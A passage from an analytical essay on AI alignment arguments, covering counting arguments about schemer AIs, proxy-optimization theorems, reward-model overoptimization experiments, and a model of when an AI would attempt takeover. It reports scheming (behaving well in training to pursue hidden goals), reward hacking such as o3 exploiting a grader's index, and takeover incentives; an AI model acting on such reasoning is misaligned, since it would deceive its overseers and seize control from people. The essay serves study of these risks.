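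Most importantly, the theorem shows that catastrophic proxies exist and can pass the test. It doesn't show that training is likely to produce one, as Cross and colleagues point out. A small calculation suggests that the harm depends heavily on the kind of errors training makes. If the best of a million states is worth 0.9, and training gives 100 randomly chosen states a random score between 0 and 1, some misgraded state will almost certainly score above 0.9, and a maximizer will choose it. That state is a random one, so the agent does no better than chance, though it has only a one in a million chance of choosing the very worst state. If training instead confused excellent states with slightly less excellent ones, 100 errors would hardly matter.

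Estimating how likely a catastrophic proxy is requires a probability for each proxy. There is evidence that trained networks favour simpler functions, but using simplicity to assign these probabilities would require knowing which language for describing functions matches real training. A function's simplicity depends on that language, which in the formal theory is set by the choice of a universal Turing machine, an idealised general-purpose computer. Cross and colleagues note that this choice can make the probability of any given function as large or as small as one likes.

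### Shares depend on how people count

The acceptable share also depends on whether we count totals or plans. The jar from earlier gets five deposits of between £1 and £10. If a total of £40 or more is acceptable, then 11 of the 46 possible totals are acceptable, or 24 percent. But only 2,998 of the 100,000 possible plans reach £40, or 3 percent. Both counts are correct, and they differ because many more plans lead to a middling total than to a high one.

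There are many more ways to count the world's possible futures, such as by arrangement of atoms, by kind of society, or by differences a historian would notice. Counting physical arrangements makes acceptable futures look extremely rare. But edible dinners are also extremely rare by that measure, and cooks make them every day, so this kind of rarity doesn't show that an outcome is hard to achieve.

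People often turn a count of possibilities into a probability using the *principle of indifference*, which means treating possibilities as equally likely when there is no reason to favour any of them. If we list two possibilities, that humanity survives or that it doesn't, the principle gives survival a 50 percent chance. If we split not surviving into ten ways it could happen, the principle gives survival one chance in eleven, even though nothing about the world has changed.

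Bertrand's paradox shows that the trouble isn't limited to silly lists. An equilateral triangle sits inside a circle with its corners on the rim, and someone draws a random chord, which is a straight line between two points on the rim. The puzzle is how likely the chord is to be longer than a side of the triangle.

- If we pick two random points on the rim and join them, the chance is 1/3.
- If we pick a random point along a radius and draw the chord through it at right angles, the chance is 1/2.
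- If we pick a random point inside the circle and make it the chord's midpoint, the chance is 1/4.

Each method spreads probability evenly over something, and no way of picking a chord is privileged, so the question has an answer only once someone specifies how to draw the chord. *Counting Arguments in AI Safety*, an essay from May 2026, uses the puzzle to criticise confident predictions about the goals of future AI. It compares choosing what to count with choosing a map projection. Greenland looks almost as big as Africa on a Mercator map, and a reader who forgets the projection will draw false conclusions about the land.

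### The case against counting arguments

A *counting argument* is an inference that, because there are many more Xs than Ys, we should expect an X unless we have a special reason to expect a Y. The recent dispute over such arguments is mostly about the goals that training might give an AI, while premise 2 is about the outcomes an agent might reach. But the inference has the same form in both cases, and an agent's goals strongly influence which outcome it picks.

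In *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, Belrose and Pope (2024) criticise a version of the argument that Joe Carlsmith, an AI safety researcher, set out in a report on scheming. A schemer is an AI that behaves well in training so that it can pursue some other goal later. The argument is that very many goals could lead an AI to scheme, while only a few specific goals would make it behave well honestly, so we should expect training to produce schemers.

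Belrose and Pope answer with a parody, which uses the same reasoning to predict that trained networks will be useless on new cases, a failure known as overfitting. Very many functions fit a network's training examples but give nonsense on everything else, and only a few also get new cases right. Yet trained networks usually handle new cases well.

One example is a network trained to add four-digit numbers on 992 of the 100 million possible problems. There are 19,999 possible answers, so a function that gets the training problems right and answers the rest at random has a 1 in 19,999 chance on each new problem. These chances multiply across problems as they did across features, but each is far lower than the 90 percent used there. The share of functions that fit the training problems and get at least half of the new ones right was too small for standard high-precision software to compute,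 yet the real network learned to add.

The parody also implies that a wider network will do worse on new cases, because it can represent more functions and most of them are bad. In practice, wider networks usually do better. This counts against any argument that infers worse results directly from more options.

Training succeeds even though bad networks exist. Belrose and Pope describe an experiment by Tom Goldstein and colleagues, who rewarded networks for failing on cases outside the training set. These "poisoned" networks got nearly all the training examples right but did about as well as guessing on other cases. Many of them lay close to a network found by ordinary training that scored 98.5 percent on new cases.

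In *Counting Arguments and AI*, Gyges compares the counting argument to a creationist one. Creationists say that evolution could never have found useful proteins because they are only a tiny fraction of the possible ones. This would be a good objection if evolution drew whole proteins at random, but it keeps small changes that help, and working proteins tend to resemble other working proteins. The proteins that let humans see red and green are about 96 percent similar, so getting one from the other is much easier than making it from scratch.

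Gyges thinks the same two points apply to AI. Training isn't a random draw, because its targets come mostly from human data and human concerns, and developers search outward from systems they already have and can study. A sudden disaster would require them to misjudge badly how far a new system was from their existing ones, or how well they understood the existing ones. Gyges grants that an AI could have goals very unlike ours and that incautious developers could cause a catastrophe, but objects to treating the size of the space as a reason to think catastrophe is inevitable.

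This comparison is a good argument against assuming a blind draw, but it is less reassuring about what selection finds. Evolution finds whatever reproduces, despite long odds. Biologists who selected animals for small populations also overcame the odds, but the result was cannibalism. Human data describes cruelty as well as kindness, and Gyges agrees that some values concerning humans are bad for humans. OpenAI's July 2026 evaluation is an example of a misjudged step.

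### Replies on behalf of counting

One reply is that the parody should count programs rather than functions. Many different programs can compute the same function, and more of them compute a simple function because it leaves more of the program free to vary. Several commenters on Belrose and Pope's essay, including the AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger, argued that a proper count should therefore favour networks that generalise.

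Suppose every program is 100 bits long and a simple rule for addition takes 20 bits. The computer ignores the other 80, so $2^{80}$ programs implement the rule. Suppose a memorising program needs 30 bits to record the training answers and another 30 to store arbitrary answers to new problems, which leaves 40 bits unused. Each of the $2^{30}$ (about a billion) possible sets of arbitrary answers gives a different function, and $2^{40}$ programs implement each function, for a total of $2^{70}$ memorising programs. There are therefore about a billion memorising functions for the one simple rule, but the simple rule has about a thousand times as many programs as all of them combined.

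So someone can accept that networks generalise and still make a counting argument, but the conclusion then depends entirely on how we weight the possibilities. A reviewer of the essay asked what counting contributes once we weight possibilities by their simplicity, and gave the example of a biased coin that lands heads 600 times in 1,000 flips. Almost every possible guess about its bias is wrong, yet we can be confident that the bias is close to 0.6.

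Defenders answered that one always needs some measure, and that intended goals are rare on every reasonable one. "The goal is helpfulness" is only one of a very large number of ways to complete "the goal is". They also denied that the success of ordinary networks carries over to an AI that knows it is in training. A network that has merely memorised its training data can be caught by testing it on a new problem, but an AI that knows it is in training can give the right answers whatever its goal is, so good performance can't rule out any goal.

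That would be a serious difference, but it arises only for systems that understand their situation and plan around it. In the simpler cases researchers have studied, small changes to training can correct a wrong goal. The reviewer cited a video-game agent that trained on levels where the coin was always at the far right and learned to go right instead of collecting the coin. Moving the coin in a couple of percent of the training episodes fixed this. A vast number of strange rules would also have fitted the altered episodes, but the agent learned the intended one.

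A similar argument took place in the comments on *Counting Arguments in AI Safety*. A commenter accepted that there is no single correct space of goals, but said that friendly goals would be a tiny part of almost any space unless someone built a lot of specific information into it. The author called this a counting argument about counting arguments. To show how such arguments can go wrong, the author imagined all the possible DNA that would produce a creature at least as intelligent as a mouse. Most of those creatures would be blobs of brain, and hardly any would have legs, but it isn't hard to set up a selection process that reliably produces legs. The author thinks nobody knows how hard it would be to set up one that reliably produces AI that doesn't kill us.

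The commenter's numbers support the author more than they support counting. The commenter starts with a 1 in $10^{9999}$ chance that a random superintelligent network is friendly. The chance rises to an average of about 20 percent after a first round of training on human data, and to perhaps 50 percent after further training. The commenter said these were the first figures that came to mind. Still, the initial share has almost no influence on the final estimate, which comes from beliefs about what training does.

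The two sides ended up fairly close. The author agreed that counting should provide some evidence, but weaker evidence the further it departs from how developers actually train these systems. Belrose and Pope reject even the looser claim that scheming deserves substantial weight because it could arise in "lots of ways", and put the chance of spontaneous scheming at perhaps 0.1 percent or less. That figure relies on their positive claims about what training favours, since refuting a counting argument only removes a reason to expect schemers.

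### Replacing volume with probability

The best response to the measure problem is to stop asking how much room acceptable outcomes take up and ask how likely a real process is to produce them. Training yields an agent, and the agent brings about an outcome. Adding up over all the agents that training might yield gives

$$P(\text{acceptable}) = \sum_{a} P(\text{training yields } a) \times P(\text{acceptable outcome} \mid a)$$

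This is still an acceptable share as defined earlier, but the measure now weights each outcome by its probability. Splitting one outcome into ten no longer changes the share, because the probabilities of the ten pieces add up to that of the original outcome.

The philosopher Michael Huemer has proposed a rule that supports the same conclusion, which Belrose and Pope discuss but don't accept. If one thing explains another, the rule lets us spread our initial probability evenly only over the possibilities for the first. An agent's choices explain the outcome, and its training explains much of how it chooses. So even someone who favors the principle of indifference shouldn't start by applying it to outcomes.

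*A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) argues that the probabilities should express the uncertainty of the agent's designer or a third party, not the agent's own beliefs. Any beliefs the designer builds into the agent are part of what needs evaluating. If the evaluation used the agent's probabilities, an agent that was wrongly certain its plans were harmless would pass.

Volume and probability can differ enormously. Scherlis and Belrose (2025), in *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random*, studied Pythia 31M, a small language model with 31 million adjustable numbers. They estimated that setting those numbers at random, as developers do before training starts, has a 1 in $10^{360{,}000{,}000}$ chance of giving a model that behaves almost exactly like it. That is about the same as the chance of correctly guessing one particular atom in the observable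 universe 4.5 million times in a row. It is far smaller than the $10^{-46}$ from the multiplication of features, yet training produced the model.

Volume may still help predict which of the successful networks training will find. Scherlis and Belrose compared an image classifier with a poisoned version that also did well on the training images, and found that the poisoned one occupied a smaller volume by the end of training. This fits what they call the volume hypothesis, that simple functions which generalise well occupy more volume, and that the chance of training finding a given low-error network is roughly proportional to its volume. They say that more work is needed to confirm any specific version of the hypothesis, and that they don't know how close their estimates are to the true volumes.

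If the hypothesis is right, one kind of counting argument could be sound. It would take the networks that do well in training and compare the volume of those that go on to act acceptably with the volume of the rest. Scherlis and Belrose's experiments covered handwritten digits, small pictures and one small language model, but none compared networks by their aims, so the volumes this argument needs are still unknown.

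Measuring the acceptable share by probability instead of volume also weakens the original argument considerably. The argument was appealing partly because premise 2 seemed knowable in advance, just by thinking about how much is possible and how particular people are about what they accept. Under the new measure, nobody can know the acceptable share without knowing how training shapes agents and how agents choose, which is the subject of premise 3. The share is now the probability that the argument was meant to estimate, so a claim that it is small can't serve as an independent reason for the conclusion.

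The size of the reachable set is also no longer evidence by itself. Adding a trillion outcomes that no trained agent would choose doesn't change the probability, but adding a single outcome that a proxy ranks first can change it a lot. Sweeping claims become harder to defend, such as the one Gyges quotes, that a mature AI's preferences are "vanishingly unlikely" to match ours "no matter how it was trained". That now has to be a claim about every way of training, supported by evidence about what training does. Experiments in which larger networks suddenly did worse on the true reward would support it, and results in which stronger models cheated less would count against it.

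A more modest version of the multiplication still holds. Suppose 1,000 features matter, and training and the agent's objective reliably settle 990 of them acceptably. If nothing steers the other ten, and each has a 90 percent chance of turning out acceptably, the probability of an acceptable outcome is 35 percent. The result depends on the number of features that selection leaves alone, which could be small even when the reachable set is vast. The calculation also assumes that the agent leaves those ten features to chance, but an agent would have a reason to push one of them to an extreme if that raised its score even slightly.

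## How an optimizer selects from a larger set

The acceptable share equals the chance of an acceptable outcome only when an agent chooses blindly, and premise 3 is about agents that don't. Suppose a fraction $a$ of the reachable outcomes is acceptable, and the agent is $w$ times as likely to pick any given acceptable outcome as any given unacceptable one. Then

$$P(\text{acceptable}) = \frac{aw}{aw + (1-a)}$$

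When $w$ is 1, selection is independent of acceptability, so the chance of an acceptable outcome is $a$, the share of outcomes that are acceptable. The cook with two hundred jars of spice can succeed even though the acceptable share is tiny, because $w$ is large. But a small $w$ can make an acceptable outcome unlikely even when the share is large. If nine outcomes in ten are acceptable and $w$ is 0.01, the chance of selecting an acceptable one is only about 8 percent.

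An agent that maximizes the true values never loses from having more options. If its reachable set grows from $R$ to $R'$, the old best outcome is still there, so

$$\max_{x \in R'} V(x) \ge \max_{x \in R} V(x)$$

This assumes that the agent knows what its options lead to and how good the results are. If it has to estimate, it maximizes its estimates, which are a proxy.

### Adding options one at a time

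In this example, each option has a proxy score and a true value, and people accept any option with a true value above zero. An agent starts with options A (5, 5) and B (7, 6). It then gains C (9, −10), and later D (12, 11).

| Options | Acceptable share | A proxy maximizer takes | True value of that choice | Best true value available |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, B | 100% | B | 6 | 6 |
| A, B, C | 67% | C | −10 | 6 |
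| A, B, C, D | 75% | D | 11 | 11 |

The acceptable share hardly changes between the last two rows, but the result goes from terrible to the best so far. Adding a hundred options at (3, −10) to just A and B lowers the acceptable share to 2 percent, but the agent still takes B. A new option changes a proxy maximizer's choice only if it scores higher than every option the agent already had, and the harm then depends on that one option. The grader's index that o3 found in Thaman's log-search task was an option like C.

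Few new options become an optimizer's top choice. If options arrive in random order, the thousandth has a one in a thousand chance of outscoring all the earlier ones, and an agent that gains a million options changes its choice only about 13 times on average. In practice, the most powerful technologies tend to arrive late, so the choice may change more often. Even so, whether a million new options are dangerous depends mostly on the few that the agent would choose.

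A proxy that is nearly right about every option can't do much damage. Suppose it is never off by more than $\varepsilon$. Write $x_U$ for the option it ranks first and $x_V$ for the truly best one. Then

$$V(x_U) \ge U(x_U) - \varepsilon \ge U(x_V) - \varepsilon \ge V(x_V) - 2\varepsilon$$

so the agent's choice is within $2\varepsilon$ of the best. In the table, the proxy is off by at most 1 on A, B and D, and by 19 on C. Disaster requires an option that the proxy overrates enormously, and a test of the agent when it had only A and B would have found a proxy that was almost perfect.

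### Why the highest scores lie at extremes

Yudkowsky hypothesizes that, for most goals people might write down or teach, the maximum tends to lie at some weird extreme of what is possible. This hypothesis, called edge instantiation, is a reason to expect badly overrated options near the top. In the smiles example, the smiles become extremely small, because halving the width of each one makes room for eight times as many.

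The AI researcher Stuart Russell observed that if an objective depends on only some of the variables a system controls, optimizing it will often push the others to extreme values. Even a goal with a moderate target, such as keeping a room at 20 degrees, can have this effect. A powerful agent that wanted to maximize the time the room spent at exactly that temperature would have reasons to brick up the windows, build a second boiler and keep people out, since they let in draughts.

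Yudkowsky uses the sorcerer's apprentice to show why patches tend to fail. An owner tells an agent to fill a cauldron, which takes four buckets of water. If the agent's score rises with the amount of water, the agent floods the workshop. The owner then forbids it to move more than 50 kilograms of material, so it builds helpers, which build more helpers, and these flood the workshop. Next, the owner changes the score to 1 for at least four buckets and 0 for anything less, so that extra water earns nothing. But the agent can still raise its chance of scoring 1 from 99.9 percent to 99.99 percent by having helpers refill the cauldron repeatedly in case something goes wrong.

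The owner might ask for any plan with an expected score above 0.999. Flooding the room and stopping at four buckets both qualify. The agent's choice between them may depend on some minor step in its planning, such as a routine that proposes whichever plan takes the least disk space to store.

The possible plans can be pictured as a polygon, with each plan's score as its height. The highest point is a corner. If we cut it off, the highest remaining point will usually be one of the two new corners, and it is only slightly lower than the old one. Each ban cuts off a corner in this way, so the agent moves to the nearest extreme that is still allowed instead of to the middle, where the owner's idea of a filled cauldron was.

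Extreme outcomes cause trouble because of what the score leaves out. They aren't bad in themselves. A surgeon, for example, wants as few bacteria in a wound as possible, ideally none. Yudkowsky concedes the same point when listing his assumptions. If human values were simple enough to write down in full, the highest-scoring plan would be what people wanted.

### A theorem about missing attributes

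Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, built a model of what happens to the things a score leaves out. In their model, a human can change the world only through a robot. A state of the world is a list of $L$ numbers, $s = (s_1, \dots, s_L)$, one for each attribute the human cares about. Attribute $i$ can't fall below some minimum $b_i$. The human's utility $U(s)$ is continuous and rises whenever any attribute rises and the rest stay the same. Resources are limited, so a state is feasible only if

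$$C(s) \le 0$$

where the cost function $C$ is also continuous and also rises with every attribute. More of anything uses something up.

The human can't list everything that matters, so the robot gets a proxy utility that depends on only $J$ of the $L$ attributes. The robot then changes the world gradually, always through feasible states, until the proxy utility is as high as possible. The model makes no other assumption about the route.

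Their first theorem is that if the world settles at some state $s^*$, every omitted attribute is at its minimum:

$$s^*_k = b_k \quad \text{for every omitted attribute } k$$

The proof is short. Suppose the robot has finished optimizing and an omitted attribute is still above its minimum. The robot could lower that attribute slightly, which would free some resources without affecting the proxy, and spend them on an attribute that the proxy counts. The proxy would rise, so the robot couldn't have finished.

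Their example is a system that ranks posts for the users of a website. Its designers care about ad revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. Utility is the sum of the four, and because attention is finite, their squares can add up to at most 100. The proxy includes only ad revenue and engagement quality, which are easier to measure than well-being. Suppose no attribute can fall below zero, and the website starts with 2 for each measured attribute and 6 for each of the others, a total of 16. The system can first raise the measured attributes without lowering the others. This brings the total to about 19.5, close to the maximum of 20, so the early results would look good. After that, it can raise the proxy only by lowering diversity and well-being. It ends with about 7.1 for each measured attribute and zero for the others, a total of about 14.1.

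An attribute's minimum might be tolerable, so Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also asked when the loss is certain to be severe. Their condition is that, for every utility level $u$, the set of states that satisfy the resource constraint and have utility of at least $u$ is compact, which here means closed and bounded. Roughly, pushing the world far enough in any direction either violates the resource constraint or makes the world bad. This can happen when each attribute yields less and less utility for the resources it takes. Their second theorem is that the condition holds if and only if optimizing every partial proxy eventually pushes utility below any given level, provided that the minimum of an omitted attribute is low enough.

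In this model, attributes affect one another only by competing for resources. A robot in the model that maximized only a factory's output would let the workers' health fall to its minimum, because health uses resources. In a real factory, sick workers produce less, so even a manager who cared only about output would look after their health up to a point. The theorem applies to omitted attributes that the agent has no use for, and people may well be useful to an AI only while it is weak.

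Partial proxies can also help in the model. If the robot can keep every omitted attribute unchanged, and the proxy weighs the rest as the human would, any gain on the proxy is also a gain for the human. The human can also keep replacing the proxy, each time choosing the attributes that currently give the most utility for the resources they use. If the robot wastes nothing and changes the world slowly enough, each round improves on the last. But the human has to know how much every attribute matters at each step, and people use proxies because they can't measure all of that.

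### Neth's two complaints

The compactness condition is both too weak and too strong, according to Neth, in *Against Proxy Optimization*. His example has two attributes, happiness $x$ and beauty $y$. Neither can fall below zero, and the feasible states are those with

$$2^x + 2^y \le 20$$

True utility is $x + y$, which has a maximum of about 6.64 when both attributes are about 3.32. The proxy is $x$ alone, perhaps because beauty is hard to measure. Compactness holds, and a proxy maximizer ends at $y = 0$ and $x \approx 4.25$, where true utility is 4.25.

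Whether that is a loss depends on the starting point. From (3, 3), utility falls from 6 to 4.25. From (2, 2), it rises from 4 to 4.25, so people end up slightly better off than if they had never used the proxy. Compactness holds in both cases, so it is too weak to distinguish them. The severe losses in the theorem require a low enough minimum, and here beauty's minimum is zero. If beauty could fall to −10, the proxy maximizer would take it there to gain another 0.07 of happiness, and true utility would end at about −5.7.

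Compactness is also too strong, because it excludes any utility function with a limit to how bad things can get. Suppose we squeeze the scores in the example into the range from 0 to 1 with the function $1/(1 + e^{-(x+y)})$. States keep the same order, so everyone makes the same choices and the proxy fails in the same way. But every state is now worth at least 0. The condition ignores the minimums, so the set of states that satisfy the resource constraint and are worth at least 0 is unbounded, and therefore not compact.

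Neth offers two replacements:

- *Minimal Balance*: in every feasible state with the highest true utility, some omitted attribute is above its minimum.
- *Actual Balance*: some omitted attribute is above its minimum now, and every feasible state in which it is at its minimum is worse than the present one.

Combined with the first theorem, Minimal Balance implies that a proxy maximizer does not reach the best state, and Actual Balance implies that it ends in a worse state than it started in. In the example, Minimal Balance holds from both starting points. Actual Balance holds from (3, 3), because no state without beauty is worth more than 4.25, but it fails from (2, 2).

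Actual Balance comes close to assuming its conclusion. Given that the agent will drive beauty to zero, it adds the assumption that a world without beauty is worse than the one we have. But people can check this assumption, and they only need to rank states to do so, not put numbers on them. Neth finds it plausible because the world is already at least somewhat well-rounded. He also stresses that the result is about the long run and doesn't show how soon the proxy fails.

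We can test how greater capability affects the example by raising the budget above 20, which lets the agent reach more states, and keeping the minimums at zero.

| Budget | Highest possible utility | Utility a proxy maximizer reaches |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 6.6 | 4.2 |
| 100 | 11.3 | 6.6 |
| 1,000 | 17.9 | 10.0 |

The proxy maximizer falls further behind the best possible result, but with a budget of 100 it already beats the starting value of 6. Here, more capability reverses the harm done at lower capability, because enough happiness makes up for the lack of beauty. If true utility were $x$ times $y$ instead, the proxy maximizer would reach zero with any budget, because each attribute would be worthless without the other. So the theorem implies disaster at high capability only if no amount of the other attributes can replace the omitted ones, or if the omitted ones can keep getting worse.

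### Proxies that leave nothing out

One possible response is to make sure the proxy includes everything people care about. Cross and colleagues studied proxies that rise with every attribute people value but may weigh those attributes differently than people do. In their example, an AI runs a restaurant and aims both to serve many meals and to satisfy its customers. Expensive ingredients mean fewer, better meals. The relevant states are those on the frontier, where the restaurant can't improve on one measure without losing on the other.

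The theorem applies when the set of feasible states is bounded. In that case, some proxy of this kind guarantees a result worth $\eta$ or less exactly when people rate some state on the frontier at $\eta$ or less. The frontier includes the point where the restaurant serves as many meals as it can and satisfies nobody. Some proxy ranks that point first, even though it gives more satisfaction a higher score when the number of meals is fixed.

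How much value is lost to a wrong weighting depends on the shape of the frontier. Suppose people value a state at $2a + b$ and the proxy scores it at $a + 2b$. If $a$ and $b$ can't be negative and must add up to at most 10, the agent chooses all $b$, which people value at 10 when 20 was possible. If instead their squares must add up to at most 100, the frontier is a quarter circle, and the agent chooses a mixture worth 17.9 out of a possible 22.4. The same mistake loses half the possible value in the first case and a fifth in the second. If the proxy includes everything people value, the agent also wastes nothing, because it ends up on the frontier. As the paper acknowledges, such a proxy can lead to the worst feasible state only if the feasible region has an odd shape.

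Another of their results concerns proxies that are accurate almost everywhere. The world is now a point in $[0,1]^n$, which could describe the positions of a fixed number of atoms in a box. People's values $f$ and the agent's values $g$ vary continuously between 0 and 1, and each reaches both ends of the scale. Researchers sample states from some probability density and make sure that large disagreements are rare:

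$$\Pr[\,|g(x) - f(x)| > \alpha\,] < \beta$$

However small Cross and colleagues make $\alpha$ and $\beta$, and whatever people's values are, some proxy passes the test and leads every sufficiently strong optimizer to the worst state. Roughly, they construct it by copying people's values and adding a very thin spike at the worst state, which raises that state's score from 0 to 1.

In the finite model, a large share of perfect states offered some protection, because a catastrophic proxy had to misgrade every one of them. The tolerance $\alpha$ removes that protection. If $\alpha$ is 0.01, a proxy can score every perfect state at 0.99 without any of those scores counting as errors, so that only the worst state gets the top score. The earlier $2\varepsilon$ guarantee doesn't help either, because it requires the error to be small everywhere, and the spike is a huge error confined to a tiny region.

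The paper concedes that this proxy isn't natural, and that a strict test would probably leave mostly good ones. The agent also has to find the spike. If one random option in a million lands on it, an agent that tries a thousand options and keeps the best has about a 0.1 percent chance of finding it, while an agent that tries ten million will almost certainly find it. A proxy with this flaw would look safe through years of modest use.

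### Experiments with learned reward models

Developers train chatbots partly with a reward model, a network that learns from people's comparisons of answers to predict which of two answers people would prefer. The reward model is a proxy in the sense used here, and researchers can vary how hard they optimize a chatbot against it.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) at OpenAI studied the effects of optimizing a chatbot against a proxy for human judgment in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Because human judgments are expensive, they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human judges and treated its score as the "gold" score. They used this model to label 100,000 comparisons, then trained smaller proxy models on those labels. They optimized the chatbot's answers against each proxy, either by reinforcement learning or by best-of-$n$, a simpler method that has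 the chatbot write $n$ answers and keeps the one the proxy scores highest.

To measure the optimization, they used KL divergence, which captures how far the system's answers have moved from those it gave at the start. For best-of-$n$ it equals $\log n - (n-1)/n$. Writing $d$ for its square root, they found that the gold score followed

$$R(d) = d(\alpha - \beta d)$$

for best-of-$n$, where $\alpha$ and $\beta$ depend on the proxy. The score rises, peaks and then falls. If the formula holds far enough out, the whole gain is gone at four times the KL divergence of the peak. For reinforcement learning, $\log d$ replaces the last $d$, and the decline is slower. The researchers chose the best-of-$n$ formula using values of $n$ up to 1,000 and then tested it successfully up to 60,000.

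Random error alone would not produce the fall. Suppose the proxy score is the gold score plus independent noise, and both follow a bell curve. Among answers with a given proxy score, the average gold score then rises with the proxy score at a rate of

$$\frac{\operatorname{Var}(\text{gold})}{\operatorname{Var}(\text{gold}) + \operatorname{Var}(\text{noise})}$$

If the true value and the proxy's error have equal variances, each extra proxy point brings only half a point of true value on average, so more optimization would still help a little. Since the gold scores fell, the proxies' errors must have been of some other kind. Errors that get worse at high scores would fit edge instantiation.

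Bigger proxies and more data gave higher peak gold scores. The size of the chatbot had less effect. A model with 6 billion parameters gained less from optimization than one with 1.2 billion because it started out better, but its gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence, and the gap between proxy and gold scores was about the same. So this experiment doesn't support the idea that a more capable system exploits a given proxy more, although Pan and colleagues did see sudden drops in some of their simulations. A falling gold score shows a loss of agreement with the gold model, which is itself only a stand-in for people.

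*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) later studied methods that train a chatbot on preferences without a separate reward model. Using GPT-4 as the judge, it found that the formula for the reinforcement learning curve also fitted these methods.

*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) showed that the result of optimizing a reward depends on how rare very large errors in that reward are. Developers often penalize a chatbot for moving too far from the original system. If very large errors are rare enough (light-tailed error), relaxing that penalty lets the best policies reach any level of true utility. If they are more common (heavy-tailed error), some policies get an arbitrarily high reward while being no more useful than the original system.

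Suppose true values follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, and an answer has a proxy score of 10. If the errors follow the same bell curve, the most likely explanation is a true value of 5 and an error of 5. But if one error in a hundred is 10 or more, the answer is almost certainly ordinary, because a true value of 10 occurs about once in $10^{23}$ draws. Selecting for high scores then just selects for errors. This "catastrophe" is still milder than option C, because it leaves the system no better than before rather than far worse. The reward models that Kwa and colleagues tested appeared to be light-tailed, but they warn that heavy tails are common in the real world and that future sources of reward could have them.

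In the most recent of these experiments, *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) studied how much optimization a given amount of human feedback can support. They used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion. They trained the proxies on 600 to 300,000 comparisons, then tested them on new prompts by having them choose among up to 8,192 answers to each.

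Their theory treats the true rewards of possible answers as independent draws from a bell curve with standard deviation $\sigma$. With $M$ comparisons and a KL divergence of at most $K$, no method can gain more than

$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K, \log(1 + 2pM)\}}$$

where $p$ is the fraction of answers that are relevant to a given prompt. The reasoning is that $M$ comparisons involve at most $2M$ answers, and the best of a few thousand draws from a bell curve isn't much better than the best of a few hundred. Beyond roughly $K = \log(pM)$, further optimization has no information left to use. The formula is a ceiling, so it shows that the extra optimization can't help, not that it must hurt.

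In the experiments, the peak gold score grew very slowly, roughly with $\sqrt{\log M}$. If the gain were proportional to that, going from $M = 600$ comparisons to 300,000 would raise the gain by about 40 percent. This fit was much better than one proportional to $M$ or $\sqrt{M}$, but for the smallest proxy the data weren't enough to distinguish $\sqrt{\log M}$ from $\log M$. No people judged the answers, and the team reweighted or selected existing answers instead of training a chatbot by reinforcement learning.

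The slow growth both supports and weakens the larger argument. The number of possible plans multiplies with every step, as in the savings jar, so if each plan needed its own comparison, no plausible amount of feedback could keep up with a search over all of them. The theory's independent draws work this way, since learning about one answer reveals nothing about the next. But human preferences have patterns, and a proxy that learned the right ones could be accurate about options nobody had compared. Premise 3 therefore depends on how well proxies generalize to the options that capability adds, and experiments on chatbot answers provide little evidence about that for options as unusual as molecular smiles.

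### Whether the AI has reason to take control

These results are about how good the outcome is for people once an agent gets to choose it. They give some reason to expect that if an AI with slightly wrong values took control of the world and optimized it hard, people would find little of value in the outcome, a claim often called value fragility. Whether the AI has reason to take control is a separate question that depends on how it rates its own alternatives.

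Suppose the AI rates a world it controls at 1, a failed attempt to take control at 0, and a world that people continue to run at $h$. If an attempt would succeed with probability $p$, and the AI has no objection to anything it would have to do along the way, it prefers to try when

$$p > h$$

If a takeover is nearly certain to succeed, even an AI that is content with the human-run world has a reason to attempt one. An AI that values the human-run world at 0.99, a successful takeover at 1 and a failed one at 0 would still prefer an attempt with a 99.9 percent chance of success. An AI with exactly the right values could have the same reason to take control, and might then run the world well. So the case for expecting a very powerful AI to take over doesn't depend on value fragility, which is instead a reason to think that people would hate the result.

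Fragility also matters to an AI deciding whether to make a risky attempt, because a world that is good by our values may be poor by the AI's, as well as the reverse. An AI that wanted tiny smiling shapes would find hardly any in a world arranged for people, so it might put $h$ at 0.01, and then a 2 percent chance of success would be enough. An AI would need better odds if its goals were closer to ours, if it strongly objected to deceiving or hurting anyone, or if it could get most of what it wanted from a small share of the world's resources and people were willing to let it have them.

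## How much an objective must say about human values

To bring an AI's goals closer to ours, a designer has to give it information about what people value. The simplest calculation suggests that very little would be enough.

Information theory measures information in bits, where one bit is the answer to one yes-or-no question. A good question halves the possibilities, so twenty of them can pick one item out of about a million. In general, hitting a target that makes up a share $s$ of the possibilities takes about

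$$\log_2 \frac{1}{s}$$

bits. A thousand features with a 90 percent pass rate left an acceptable share of about $10^{-46}$, and a target that small needs only about 153 bits. The words "leek and potato soup" take up 160 bits in a computer file.

A tiny acceptable share doesn't by itself mean that the target takes many bits to describe. Suppose the designer and the AI share a very long list of random outcomes, and the first acceptable one turns up after roughly $10^{46}$ entries. The designer can identify it by sending its position, a number of about 46 digits. This counts only the length of the message, and finding the right entry might be far beyond any designer.

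Those 153 bits specify only one good outcome, which the AI may be unable to bring about. A diner who orders leek and potato soup hasn't told the cook what to make if there are no leeks, so the diner needs a second choice, and perhaps many more. If each dish independently has a one in ten chance of being possible that evening, the cook will have to check ten choices on average to find one that works. To be 99 percent sure of getting dinner, the diner has to list 44 dishes.

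### A lower bound

Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, prove a theorem about an AI designer in the diner's position. The designer gives an agent a proxy reward $\hat r$ that scores outcomes, and has to fix it before anyone knows exactly which outcomes will be attainable. The agent then learns all about its environment and chooses the policy with the highest expected proxy reward. Each outcome also has a true reward $r^*$ between −1 and 1. If the expected true reward is to reach a safety threshold $V^\dagger$, then

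$$I(r^*; \hat r) \ge \frac{1}{p} \times D(V^\dagger \,\|\, q)$$

where

- $I(r^*; \hat r)$ is the number of bits of information that the proxy carries about the true reward. A designer who conveys the proxy in a message of fixed length needs at least this many bits.
- $p$ is attainability, the chance that an agent who knows its environment and tries for a particular outcome will get it, averaged over the environments it might face. The theorem uses the figure for the most attainable outcome.
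- $q$ is a baseline, the true reward that people can expect if the agent optimizes an unrelated objective, plus half a standard deviation.
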